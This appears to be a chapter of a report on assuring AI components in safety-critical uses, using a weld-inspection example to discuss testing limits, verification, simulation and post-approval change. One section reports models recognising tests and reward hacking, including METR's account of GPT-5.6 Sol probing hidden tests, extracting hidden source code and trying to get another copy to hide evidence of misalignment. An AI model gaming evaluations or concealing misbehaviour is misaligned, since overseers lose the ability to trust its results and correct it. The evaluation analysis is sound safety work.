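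Test inputs also have to occur with the same frequencies as inputs in service. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the two distributions must be identical, not just very similar. They describe software that fails whenever a particular combination of inputs switches on its maintenance mode. The operating history shows no failures because the mode was never used. If that combination occasionally occurs in a new application, the software will fail each time, although the two sets of inputs differ in only one respect. The blurred X-ray images had the same effect on the weld component's test.

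This condition makes it awkward to combine statistical testing with a search for weaknesses. A tester who picks the hardest images finds more errors per hour but cannot use the number of successes in the formula, because the sample no longer resembles the plant's output. The manufacturer needs both kinds of test and has to keep their results separate.

Testing also requires someone to recognise every failure. This is hard for the weld component because inspectors disagree about the labels, and some errors never appear in the test results. If inspectors overlook the same faint cracks as the component, they label those welds "sound". The test then doesn't count those images as demands, and the component gets a perfect score on the remaining cracks.

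Finally, the system has to stay unchanged. If the developers retrain the component after 2,000 successes, the count goes back to zero. Changes in the plant also matter because they alter how often each input occurs.

Some dependencies are hidden even from the people who wrote the software. In another of Ladkin and Littlewood's examples, developers had tried to avoid using satellite positioning signals in a program and assured the assessors that it did not depend on them. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the program soon stopped working as intended. Had the signals remained available, the program could have run for years without anyone discovering the dependency.

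### The classic results

Researchers established the limits of testing for conventional software long before neural networks were widely proposed for critical functions. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer who knows only that a program has run for some time without failing. They concluded that the program has an even chance of running at least as long again without failing, so 1,000 hours without failure give even odds of another 1,000. If a standard requires even odds of surviving a million hours and the testers have time for only 1,000, the observer must already have believed before the test began that the program would meet the standard.

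Finding and repairing faults does not remove the limits of testing, because faults that often cause failures show up first and the remaining ones take increasingly long to appear. In failure data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

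Butler and Finelli (1993) reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. For a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission, they calculated that one unit on test would take more than a million years on average to fail once. With 10,000 units running at the same time, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and they noted that testers could rarely afford more than ten units.

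Butler and Finelli found a partial exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested much faster than they operate. In theory, if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.32 years. The weld component is such a system, because about three cracked welds reach it each day and a computer can test it on thousands of stored images in minutes. The difficulty is therefore obtaining the images and the correct answers for them, not finding enough computer time.

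Butler and Finelli warned that judging whether an output is correct often takes much longer than producing it. Adelard expects that most AI tests will need a person to label the input beforehand or review the output. To collect images of 2,995 cracked welds at the rate they occur, inspectors would have to review about 600,000 images. At one minute each, that is 10,000 hours of work, or about six years for one full-time inspector.

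The best-known calculation for AI is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report on self-driving cars from the research organisation RAND. The report starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the death rate for self-driving cars is no higher, developers would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would require about 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 400 years.

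These figures apply to deaths. Kalra and Paddock say that a few million miles could be enough to test for injuries and crashes, which are far more common, if the cars performed perfectly. On the same assumptions, a larger fleet of 10,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in 46 days. But a manufacturer with 10,000 cars on the road has usually already been allowed to sell or operate them, which is the decision the test was meant to inform.

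In a discussion quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), Strigini defends the argument's conclusion as right for anyone whose only evidence of safety is the distance driven without an accident. He also notes that it assumes neither the car nor the way people use it changes. That assumption does not hold for developers who update their software every few weeks.

### Can other evidence fill the gap?

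Very reliable software exists, but there is a limit to what people can show in advance about its reliability. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches, which for a long time reportedly met a requirement of at most three minutes' downtime a year. People know this from watching many copies in use. A target of 10⁻⁹ failures an hour is not absurd, because for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years it amounts to roughly a 1 in 10 chance of at least one such failure.

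*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, the general industrial standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its highest integrity level, but also recognises that very high reliability is extremely difficult to demonstrate that way. Other evidence is therefore needed alongside testing.

A good record is one candidate. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a development method has succeeded in n projects out of n, an observer with no other knowledge should give the next project a probability of success of

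(n + 1) / (n + 2).

By this estimate, the next product still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short after ten successes in a row. Engineers can gain more confidence by keeping a design simple and changing a trusted product in small steps, though Littlewood and Strigini expected these practices to help less in software than in other engineering.

AI weakens even these aids. Retraining can change the whole network, as in the repair of the missed edge crack, so developers cannot count on a small step having small effects. Reviewers cannot check the result by reading it either. Adelard considers it unlikely, in many cases, that any amount of testing could give as much confidence in an AI component as people expect in conventional software.

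Shipping a pipe only if two components both pass it would reduce the testing needed if their failures were independent, but they rarely are. If each component missed 1 crack in 32 and their failures were independent, both would miss the same crack about once in 1,000 demands, and the testers could establish each component's rate with only 95 tests. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one component fails, the other is more likely to fail too. If 1 crack in 100 is so faint that both components miss it, the pair misses at least 10 in 1,000. To find out how often the components fail together, the testers would have to test the pair, which again takes 2,995 demands.

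Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, prefer to make the AI less critical. They would let it do the work that benefits from it and leave safety to a conventional layer, such as a reactor's trip system. For instance, the manufacturer could pressure-test every pipe with water before shipping it. If this test caught 9 in 10 of the cracked pipes that the component missed, the component could miss as many as 1 in 100, and demonstrating this would take 299 tests. The plant would have to measure the 9 in 10 figure on cracks that the component misses, because these may be small cracks that also survive the pressure test.

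### What a proof about a network proves

Formal verification replaces sampling with mathematical proof. For a neural network, an engineer specifies a set of inputs and a property of the outputs, and a program tries to prove that the output has the property for every input in the set. With images, the set is usually one test image and every variation of it in which no pixel changes by more than a small amount, ε. The property is that the network's answer stays the same.

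A small invented network illustrates this. Its inputs are the brightnesses of two pixels, a and b, each between 0.4 and 0.6. One neuron calculates a − b and replaces negative results with zero. The other does the same for b − a. The final score is 0.8 minus the sum of the two results, and the network flags a crack if the score is above 0.5.

The quick method tracks the range of each quantity separately. Each neuron's result lies between 0 and 0.2, so the method can guarantee only a score of at least 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.4. This is below 0.5, so the proof fails. But the two neurons can never both be at 0.2, because a − b and b − a have opposite signs. The verifier therefore splits the problem into two cases. If a is at least b, the second neuron gives zero, and if b is larger, the first neuron gives zero. The score is at least 0.6 in both cases, and together they cover every input, so the network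 always flags a crack in this range.

Each neuron that could be on either side of zero may double the number of cases, so thirty such neurons can produce about a billion. Practical tools avoid many of these splits by calculating tighter ranges, but the work can still grow very quickly. It depends on ε as well as the size of the network, because most neurons stay on one side of zero when the range is narrow.

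The collision-avoidance networks are small enough for useful proofs. The 45 networks that took up 2.4 megabytes average about 13,000 numbers each, assuming four bytes per number. They take only a few inputs, such as distance and heading, so engineers can state a property that covers a large and meaningful region and check it against the table. For deep networks with large numbers of parameters, however, Winther and Fredriksen judge that formal verification is "not a practical reality".

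Even a successful proof for the weld component would not show that it recognises cracks. Every proof of this kind would also succeed for a network that classified every weld as sound, because its answer would never change. If the component misses the crack in a test image, a proof would show only that it also misses the crack in all the slightly altered copies.

Proving robustness for a larger ε can guarantee a wrong answer. Suppose a faint crack is 2 shades of grey darker than the steel around it, and the verifier proves that the component's answer stays the same when any or all pixels change by up to 3 shades each. Brightening the crack's pixels by 2 shades is within that limit and makes the crack disappear. The component must then give the same answer for the cracked weld and for an identical weld without a crack, so it is wrong about one of them.

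Such proofs also cover little of the variation in images at the plant. If a pipe shifts by a few millimetres, many of the pixels at its edges change by far more than 3 shades. The new image falls outside the proven range around the old one, although an inspector would hardly notice the difference. A proof about small pixel changes is good evidence that slight electronic noise in the detector will not make the system miss a crack it would otherwise catch, but it does not show that the system recognises cracks correctly in general.

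Verifiers can prove stronger statements about the part of a system that decides what to do. For automatic emergency braking, Rueß and Burton define a set of safe states and ask for proof that braking from any of them leads to another safe state. The proof would be about actual positions and speeds, but the braking system has only estimates from its cameras and neural networks. If a network fails to detect a cyclist, the car may be outside the safe set even if every step of the proof is correct.

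Littlewood and Strigini objected in 1993 that a proof about conventional software concerns a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match reality. Engineers in other fields allow for such mismatches by adding a margin of strength, but there is usually no way to do this with software. Proofs can also contain mistakes, whether people or programs produce them. If someone finds a mistake in a proof, the software's true failure rate could be anything from very low to very high.

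### Simulated tests

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need ways to demonstrate safety besides test-driving. Simulation, in which a computer generates the test inputs, is an obvious candidate. The manufacturer could draw artificial cracks on images of sound welds, or calculate how an X-ray beam would pass through a modelled pipe. Either method could produce images of a million cracked welds before the plant produced a thousand real ones.

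Another advantage of simulated images is that the right answer is known. The program that draws a crack records its position and depth, so inspectors, who might disagree, don't need to label the image. Testers can also create conditions that are rare or dangerous in reality, and change one at a time. For example, they could lengthen a crack from 2 to 4 millimetres in small steps to look for lengths at which the component performs poorly.

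But simulated tests support claims only about simulated welds. If the component catches 3 million artificial cracks without a miss, the formula gives 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than about 1 in a million of the cracks the simulator generates. Suppose 1 real crack in 500 is of a branching type that the simulator never generates, and the component misses every crack of that type. It then misses at least 2 real cracks in 1,000, twice the target, and more simulated tests would not reveal this.

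Adelard notes that even the most detailed simulation models simplify or approximate, and that people understand little about how small differences in training data affect a trained network. It therefore expects that it will be difficult to build confidence in a component trained only on simulated data, though such data could help to address weaknesses in other datasets. Testing on artificial examples has a similar problem, because a component may detect an artificial crack by its slightly sharper edges and still miss real ones.

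The manufacturer can check the simulator by simulating 500 real cracked welds and comparing the component's scores on the real and simulated images. If the real images score 0.7 on average and the simulated ones 0.95, the simulated cracks are too easy. Comparing misses would be less informative, because a component that meets the target of 1 miss in 1,000 would probably miss none of the 500 cracks in either version. Even close agreement between the scores on 500 ordinary cracks is little evidence that the simulator is accurate for the rare types, on which the target depends. Checking those would require many real examples, which the manufacturer used simulation to avoid collecting.

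Simulation is more reliable when it finds a failure. If the component misses simulated cracks beside a scratch, the developers can make a few such cracks in scrap pipe, X-ray them and see whether it misses those too. This takes a handful of real welds instead of thousands, and the result doesn't depend on the simulator.

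## Unpredictable and changing behaviour

A test, whether on real or simulated welds, records how one version of a component behaved on particular inputs on a particular day. The people who approve the component need to know how it will behave afterwards. They often call AI "unpredictable" when its later behaviour surprises them, but the word covers several problems that call for different evidence:

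- Random variation. The same input gives different outputs on different runs. Many language models choose each word partly at random, so the model that summarises the plant's weld records may mention a borderline weld in one run and omit it in the next.
- Unforeseen behaviour. The output for a given input never varies, but nobody expected it. The weld component might pass a deep crack because a scratch runs beside it.
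- Test-dependent behaviour. The system behaves one way during tests and another way in use, because something in the input distinguishes the two.
- Change after approval. The system, or the world around it, is no longer the one that the testers examined.

Statistical testing handles random variation well. If testers draw sets of records as they occur in service and run the model once on each set, the error rate they measure already includes this variation. Testing with a fixed list of cases handles it less well. If the model goes wrong in 5 per cent of runs on each of ten cases, a tester who runs each case once has a 60 per cent chance (0.95¹⁰) of seeing no errors.

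Random variation also makes errors harder to investigate, because the input that led to an error may give a correct answer when it is run again. To reproduce the error, developers can record the random numbers or switch off the random choice. Even then, a computer that handles several requests at once may add numbers in a different order, and the rounding differences can change which word the system chooses when two are almost equally likely.

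### A frozen model can still surprise

The weld component has no random step, and its weights no longer change. Adelard notes that such a component, like any software, gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. This makes it repeatable, but people may still be unable to predict an output without running the component. For example, the hash function in Zhao's framework is short, public and deterministic, but nobody can predict what code it will give a model file without running it on the file.

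Repeatability is also of limited use because the plant never takes exactly the same image twice. Two X-rays of the same weld contain slightly different electronic noise, so the first might score 0.51 and go to an inspector, while the second scores 0.49 and the pipe ships. To the staff, this looks random. Adelard warns that such sensitivity to noise can make an AI component's output oscillate while the signal it measures stays constant.

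Adelard expects more surprises on inputs that the training data represents poorly, such as those produced when another part of the system fails. If a row of the X-ray detector stops working and leaves a black line across every image, the component has to work on images unlike any in its training data.

Unexpected behaviour is also harder to anticipate when a system can do more. The weld component can only miss a crack or raise a false alarm, so the manufacturer can at least list the kinds of error it can make. An AI agent that takes 20 steps, with 10 options at each, has 10²⁰ possible sequences of actions. A step that is harmless in one sequence may be dangerous in another.

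### Plausible but false output

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, given the text so far. That step does not check the resulting sentence against the facts. Reports that mention a borderline weld often go on to say that an inspector re-examined it and found it sound, so the model may write this even if no such inspection took place. Engineers call such output a hallucination. Adelard considers hallucinations generally impossible to eliminate from language models, and wants designers to build detection and correction into the wider system.

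Conventional software can also produce false output, but many of its failures are visible, such as an error message or an empty field. A model describes an invented inspection in the same grammar and tone as a real one. Adelard warns that this fluency leads people to credit a model with an understanding of the subject it may not have. Omissions and bias can be much harder to notice than false statements, because a reader sees only the welds that the summary mentions.

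Small error rates add up in a long text. Suppose a summary contains 40 statements, each with a 99.5 per cent chance of being true, and the errors are independent. The whole summary is correct with probability

0.995⁴⁰ ≈ 0.82,

so almost one summary in five contains a false statement. A tester who reports "99.5 per cent accuracy" and a manager who wants to sign the page without checking it are concerned with different claims.

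The manufacturer can catch some of these errors with conventional software that checks that every weld number in the summary exists and that each measurement matches the database. But the more of the summary such software can check, the less the manufacturer needs a language model to write it. Adelard considers it easier to justify a system that only retrieves relevant documents and leaves people to read the originals. For summaries, it asks whether the reader will have the time, experience and knowledge to spot an error, particularly if the AI was meant to save time or allow the use of less skilled staff.

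### Correct behaviour that looks like failure

People can also mistake a correct output for an error. Suppose the weld component flags 40 test images that inspectors have labelled "sound", and the tester records 40 false alarms. Cutting the welds open might reveal that 10 have cracks too faint for the inspectors to see, but nobody does this. The developers add all 40 images to the training data as examples of sound welds, and the next version passes faint cracks that the old one caught.

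The operator of a system that plans a series of actions has to judge its behaviour before the plan is complete. For example, a robot clearing waste from a closed nuclear site might drive away from the container it is supposed to collect, either to avoid a weak patch of floor or because it has lost track of its position. Adelard notes that AI systems often reach their goals in ways that developers and operators did not anticipate, and that the first steps of the best plan may look just like a failure.

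An operator who stops the robot may prevent an accident or interrupt a good plan. If the site counts every intervention as a failure, its records could overstate the robot's failure rate and contribute to a false rejection. There is also a danger that operators will fail to intervene when they should, and it grows with experience, because an operator who has watched several odd manoeuvres end well may let the next one continue even though the robot is lost.

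### Recognising tests and exploiting the score

Conventional software can behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Programmers had written that function, so a reviewer with access to the code could have found it. A language model can learn similar behaviour without anyone writing it, so there is no code in which reviewers could find it.

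In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside testers reported that some models write in their reasoning that a task looks like a test. Such a remark shows that the model can detect a difference between a test and real use, which is a precondition for acting on it, but not that the model would have acted differently in real use.

Other models raise their scores without doing the task. One likely cause is reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward, including unintended shortcuts. Adelard therefore emphasises that developers have to justify that the reward correctly represents the requirements.

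METR (2026), which later examined the agents' attack on Hugging Face, ran into this problem in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR wanted to estimate the model's "50% time horizon". eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the estimated time people would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing, not how long the model can run. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the evaluation used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

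METR defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same kind of agent software. In some intermediate submissions, the model included code designed to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave details of the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored these attempts.

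| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Far beyond the range in which the tasks give reliable results |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, although the model and the test runs are the same. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

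How to score cheating also depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Someone who wants to use the model for programming should not count an answer obtained by cheating as a success. But someone who wants to show that the model is too weak to be dangerous can't safely count it as a failure, because the model might have solved the task honestly without the shortcut. Undetected cheating would also distort the results, because it would be counted as success. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

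METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but it rests less on the independent test than readers might assume from the phrase "external evaluation". METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but it advises the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

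### What a clean result is worth

A model's ability to recognise tests weakens good results as evidence more than bad ones. A model that misbehaves in a test has still shown that it can misbehave, but one that behaves well may be either a good model or a bad one that detected the test.

In the example of 100 candidate systems, the better process accepted 72 of the 80 good systems and 2 of the 20 bad ones, so 2.7 per cent of the approved systems were bad. Suppose half of the bad systems behave like good ones whenever they detect a test. The process then accepts 9 of those 10 and 1 of the other 10, so 10 of the 82 approved systems are bad, or 12 per cent. Repeating the same tests would not help, because a system that detected them once would probably detect them again.

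GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and attempts to conceal misbehaviour were obvious enough for people to notice. METR found this reassuring in one respect, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR would be more worried if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. This concern has some basis, since GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the test environment, and the incidents that OpenAI reported included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to hide evidence of misalignment.

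METR considers how the developer obtained a test result as well as the result itself. If tests were the only evidence, the safety claim would be impossible to support, since METR would treat both misbehaviour and its absence as bad signs. METR credits OpenAI with not training the model against its written reasoning, with extensively monitoring the model's use inside the company, and with sharing the incidents it found. Training against the written reasoning would put pressure on the model to hide its intentions. A decline in misbehaviour is more credible if OpenAI continues these practices. Checking whether it has done so requires deep access to its systems, and METR considers such a check impossible in a traditional evaluation before release.

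### How an approved system changes

Even if a system was tested honestly and realistically, it can change in several ways after approval, and its operator cannot always predict these changes.

| Source of change | What changes | Can the operator see it coming? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning in operation | The weights, continually | No, because each update depends on data that has yet to arrive |
| Periodic retraining | The weights, in one step | Yes |
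| Supplier update | A model or program that another company controls | Only if the supplier announces it |
| Accumulated memory | Stored notes that become part of later inputs | Only by reading the notes |
| Changing environment | The inputs | Sometimes |

With periodic retraining, testers can at least examine a fixed version before it enters service. However, Adelard notes that even changing the order of the training data can significantly change the resulting model.

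A supplier can change part of a system without any decision by the system's operator. *Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues, 2019) lists changes to third-party components, which may come without notice, among the sources of uncertainty in software. If the pipe manufacturer uses a language model over the internet, it doesn't have the model file and so cannot calculate a hash. It could specify a fixed version in the contract and run the same 50 sets of weld records through the model every morning. Because the model's output varies randomly, one changed summary would mean little, but a sudden change across many of them would suggest a new model.

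Memory can change how a system behaves even when its weights are frozen. Some products built on language models store notes from earlier conversations and add them to later inputs. Suppose an engineer tells the model in March to omit cracks shorter than 2 millimetres from one customer's report, and the product stores the instruction without the customer's name. In June the model omits short cracks from every customer's reports. The model file's hash has not changed, and a tester who starts with an empty memory will find nothing wrong. The manufacturer therefore needs to record the stored notes as part of the version, test the system with realistic notes, and be able to delete them.

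### A new X-ray machine

The environment can change the miss rate even if every part of the AI system stays the same. Suppose the weld component misses exactly 1 crack in 1,000. The plant then buys a different X-ray machine, which takes 10 per cent of the images of cracked welds. Its images have lower contrast, and the component misses 5 per cent of those cracks. The overall miss rate becomes

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0059.

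This is nearly six times the target. Of every 1,000 cracked welds, an average of 5.9 now ship instead of 1. The new machine accounts for 5 of them, so improving the component on images from the old machines could not bring the rate back to the target.

A smaller change can also push the overall miss rate above the target. Even if the component missed only 1 crack in 2,000 on the old machines, which would appear to leave a comfortable margin, this would happen as soon as the new machine supplied slightly more than 1 per cent of the demands.

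Conventional software also performs worse when its surroundings change, but Adelard considers AI more susceptible. Developers design conventional software to work across the whole specified range of inputs, whereas training usually optimises a model for the most common inputs in its data. The description of the operating conditions must therefore cover which inputs may occur and how often. Training on a wider variety of images can make the component more resilient, but may make it less accurate on ordinary ones.

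The new machine is a relatively easy case because somebody ordered it, so the change was known in advance. The manufacturer's claim is still true, since it covers only the stated equipment, but it no longer covers everything the plant does. Before using the machine, the manufacturer could X-ray 59 cracked welds with it. A component that misses 5 per cent would miss at least one of these with about 95 per cent probability. Passing this test would rule out a change as large as this one with fairly little testing, but showing that the component meets the target of 1 miss in 1,000 on the new machine would take 2,995 demands.

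Slow degradation of a detector doesn't prompt a test the way delivery of new equipment would. The images lose a little contrast each month, with no clear day on which they stop meeting the approved conditions. Adelard notes that users may continue to trust the system because it worked well when it was new.

### Why learning in operation is so hard to assure

If the component kept learning, it might adapt to the new machine by itself. Adelard acknowledges this benefit, especially where inputs change slowly and operators can give feedback, but considers such systems infeasible to assure in most cases, because the manufacturer would have to vouch in advance for versions that depend on images nobody has taken yet. Adelard adds that nobody can currently predict precisely how new inputs will change such a component's behaviour.

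Testing in service cannot make up for this. About three cracked welds reach the component each day, so if it updates its weights every night, each version processes about three before it is replaced. A test of the target takes 2,995 cracked welds, and results for earlier versions are weak evidence about the current one.

The feedback at the plant would also be one-sided. Inspectors examine only the welds the component flags, so they can correct false alarms but not misses. The component would receive many examples of welds it had scored too high and almost none of welds it had scored too low, so its scores could gradually fall. The inspectors would then see fewer false alarms and believe the component was improving, while more cracked pipes shipped.

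Adelard would limit learning in operation to applications that can tolerate any future behaviour of the AI. One way to meet this condition is to restrict what can change. Suppose the component's weights stay fixed and the software adjusts only the threshold, between 0.3 and 0.5, to keep the inspectors' workload steady. Since lowering the threshold never adds misses, the miss rate measured at 0.5 is an upper limit for every setting the software can choose. The manufacturer can assure this system in advance because it adapts so little, but the system could not learn to recognise cracks in the new machine's images.

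### Evidence that keeps pace with the system

Self-adaptive systems change themselves during operation to cope with changing conditions. Weyns and colleagues propose "perpetual assurance" for these systems. Throughout a system's life, people and the system jointly produce new evidence that it meets its requirements, and keep the assurance argument up to date. Engineers still use traditional methods, before the system runs, for the parts that uncertainty hardly affects.

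The idea works best when a formula or formal model connects the change to the property that matters. Suppose a service fails only if two independent servers fail together, and the requirement allows this on at most 1 day in 1,000. Each server normally fails on 1 day in 100, so both fail on 1 day in 10,000. If one server's rate rises to 5 days in 100, a program can use the model to calculate the new rate for the service, 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or 1 day in 2,000. The operator then knows within seconds that the service still meets its requirement. No comparable formula links the weld component's weights, or the contrast of its images, to its miss rate.

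Weyns and colleagues set ten requirements for perpetual assurance, several of which would be hard for the weld plant to meet. The process must observe and quantify the sources of uncertainty, including combinations of them. It must provide evidence for the tools, people and procedures used in assurance, because a faulty checking program could approve a dangerous change. Its activities must not disrupt the system, and human experts must be able to audit the results.

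The process must also update the argument before the system begins any operation that the old argument does not cover. At the weld plant, the software would have to recognise images from the new machine and send them all to inspectors, whose labels would supply new test data. Perpetual assurance can show the manufacturer when its evidence no longer applies, but new evidence would accumulate slowly because the machine produces images of only about 100 cracked welds a year. At that rate, collecting 2,995 demands would take 30 years. Even a target of 1 miss in 100 for that machine would need 299 demands, or three years of full human inspection.

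DNV (2026), a Norwegian assurance and risk management company, recommends a similar approach for industry. It argues that one-time assurance is insufficient because AI is not a fixed, predictable component. DNV says operators should monitor the system in real time, regularly update the evidence, and re-evaluate the risks and even the requirements. Its *Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* adds that existing assurance methods can manage AI risks only if operators combine them with MLOps, the engineering practices for running and updating machine-learning models in service. DNV has a commercial interest in continuing assurance work, but the calculation for the new X-ray machine supports its main point.

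Continuous assurance works only if operators can quickly measure something closely related to the harm. The manufacturer can easily monitor how often the component flags a weld. If it normally flags 2 per cent of images, the new machine's roughly 1,700 images a month should produce about 34 flags, and a total of only 15 would be a clear warning within the first month. However, the drop would not show whether the component was missing more cracks or raising fewer false alarms.

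To measure misses directly, someone has to examine welds that the component passed. With 5.9 cracks missed a year, inspectors who checked a random 1 per cent of these welds would find one about every 17 years on average. They would do better to concentrate on images from the new machine and those with unusually low contrast. The manufacturer also has to decide beforehand what result will require stopping the component, who has the authority to stop it, and whether enough inspectors will be available to take over. Otherwise, monitoring may reveal a problem that nobody corrects.

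### Approving changes in advance

American regulation of medical devices offers a more limited solution. Manufacturers normally need new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for changes that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, which discourages them from improving an AI component often. Under a law passed in 2022, they can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with the device. Brown and Szewczyk explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) that a manufacturer with an approved plan can make the changes it covers without a new application for each one. The plans are optional, as an official stressed in an FDA webinar (*Final Guidance*, transcript, 2025).

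The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends a plan with three parts. A description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes and states how often they will happen, whether software or people will implement them, and whether they will apply to every device or vary between sites. A modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, with acceptance criteria set beforehand. An impact assessment compares the benefits and risks and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks. The 2025 edition keeps this structure.

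Changes that may suit a plan include retraining on new data of the same type and accepting images from another make of scanner. A medical version of the new X-ray machine could therefore qualify. The manufacturer would describe the type of machine, commit to testing the component on images from it, and promise not to use the component with that machine unless the component passed. All changes must stay within the device's intended use. The manufacturer will probably need a new application if it makes a planned change without following the protocol, and will generally need one to change the plan itself.

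The rules also address the risk that a model gets slightly worse with each update while every version looks acceptable compared with the one before. In one common route to market, manufacturers show that a new device is equivalent to one already on sale. If the older device has a change plan, they must compare the new device with the version the FDA originally authorised, before any changes under the plan. This prevents a series of small declines from lowering the standard for the next device unnoticed.

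A plan works only if the manufacturer can foresee the changes and has a test that can detect a bad update. The FDA reviews the method once and does not intend to check whether each change made under it was adequate. This saves work, but a flaw in the test, such as having no blurred images, could affect every later version.

The plan also needs enough new data. Two retrained versions a year, each tested on 2,995 new cracked welds, would require about six times as many cracked welds as the plant produces. The FDA recommends test data that is independent of the training data and generally comes from different sites. Following that recommendation is more practical for a common disease than for a rare defect at one factory.

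The FDA's guidance covers automatic updates, but in practice its position is closer to Adelard's judgement on learning in operation than this suggests. The FDA acknowledges that automatic updates add complexity, and suggests that manufacturers limit what the updates can change. At a meeting in November 2024, an FDA official said that the agency had approved change plans but had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device, according to Healthcare Dive. The tighter the limits on such a device, the more it resembles the weld component with an adjustable threshold, for which a single test covered every permitted setting.

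## Combining doubt about the assurance with the rate of wrong outputs

An assessor of the weld component might conclude that it misses no more than 1 crack in 1,000, but put the chance of being wrong about this at 5 per cent. The 5 per cent covers everything that could have gone wrong with the assurance, such as unrepresentative images, inconsistent labels or a change since the test. Bloomfield and Rushby say that an assurance case should establish both how safe the system is and how confident people can be in that assessment. But to make a decision, the plant manager needs to know what the two figures together imply about missed cracks.

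### A worst-case bound

Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, derived a simple way to combine doubt about a claim with the rate of failure. Let y be the highest probability of failure on demand that the claim allows, and let x be the doubt, which is the assessor's probability that the claim is false.

- With probability 1 − x the claim is true, and the system fails on the next demand with a probability of at most y.
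- With probability x the claim is false. The assessor has not said how bad the system would then be, so the worst case is that it fails every time.

The probability of failure on the next demand is therefore at most

(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy.

Nobody can safely use a lower figure knowing only x and y, because an assessor could hold exactly these worst-case beliefs.

For the weld component, y is 0.001 and x is 0.05, so the bound is 0.05 + 0.001 − 0.00005 = 0.05095, or about 0.051. Of the 1,000 cracked welds a year, up to 51 could therefore ship on average, instead of 1. Nearly all of the 51 come from the doubt. If the developers could claim 1 miss in 10,000 with the same doubt, the bound would fall only from 0.051 to 0.0501. Halving the doubt instead would reduce the bound to 0.026.

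Bloomfield and colleagues saw engineers argue in real safety cases that high confidence in 1 failure in 10,000 makes it safe to claim 1 in 1,000. The bound supports this reasoning only if confidence in the stronger claim is at least 99.91 per cent. For a target of 1 in 100,000, that confidence would have to exceed 99.999 per cent. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that real experts would express such confidence, or be believed if they did.

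### How wrong could the claim be?

A component that has caught thousands of cracks in tests is unlikely to miss every crack in the plant. Suppose the assessor is certain that it would miss no more than 1 in 10 even if the claim were false. The bound becomes

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00595,

or about 6 cracked pipes a year instead of 51. Bloomfield and colleagues mention this kind of limit, in which the assessor is sure of not being wrong by more than a factor of 100, but warn that it is harder to defend. The blurred images described earlier would respect the limit, since they made the component miss 1 crack in 20. A broken detector that spoils every image might not.

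The assessor can also doubt the limit itself. If a component that fails the first claim has a 10 per cent chance of also exceeding the limit, and misses everything when it does, the bound rises to 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.01045. Bloomfield and Rushby call this repeated questioning of how wrong one might be a "chain of confidence".

Doubt raises the expected failure rate even without worst-case assumptions, because a failure rate cannot be below zero but can be far above its most likely value. Bloomfield and colleagues describe an assessor who thinks the most likely rate is 3 failures in 1,000 demands, but is uncertain enough that the expected rate is 10 in 1,000. They also asked 12 experts to judge a nuclear safety function. Three expressed their doubts by giving it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90 per cent confident that it failed on no more than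 1 demand in 100, yet their beliefs implied an expected failure rate of about 1 in 100.

### Why a test does not supply the doubt

The doubt, x, is the chance that a component that has passed the test is worse than the target. It can't be read off the test report. If 2,995 tests without a miss give 95 per cent confidence in the target, the remaining 5 per cent is the chance that a component exactly at the target would pass.

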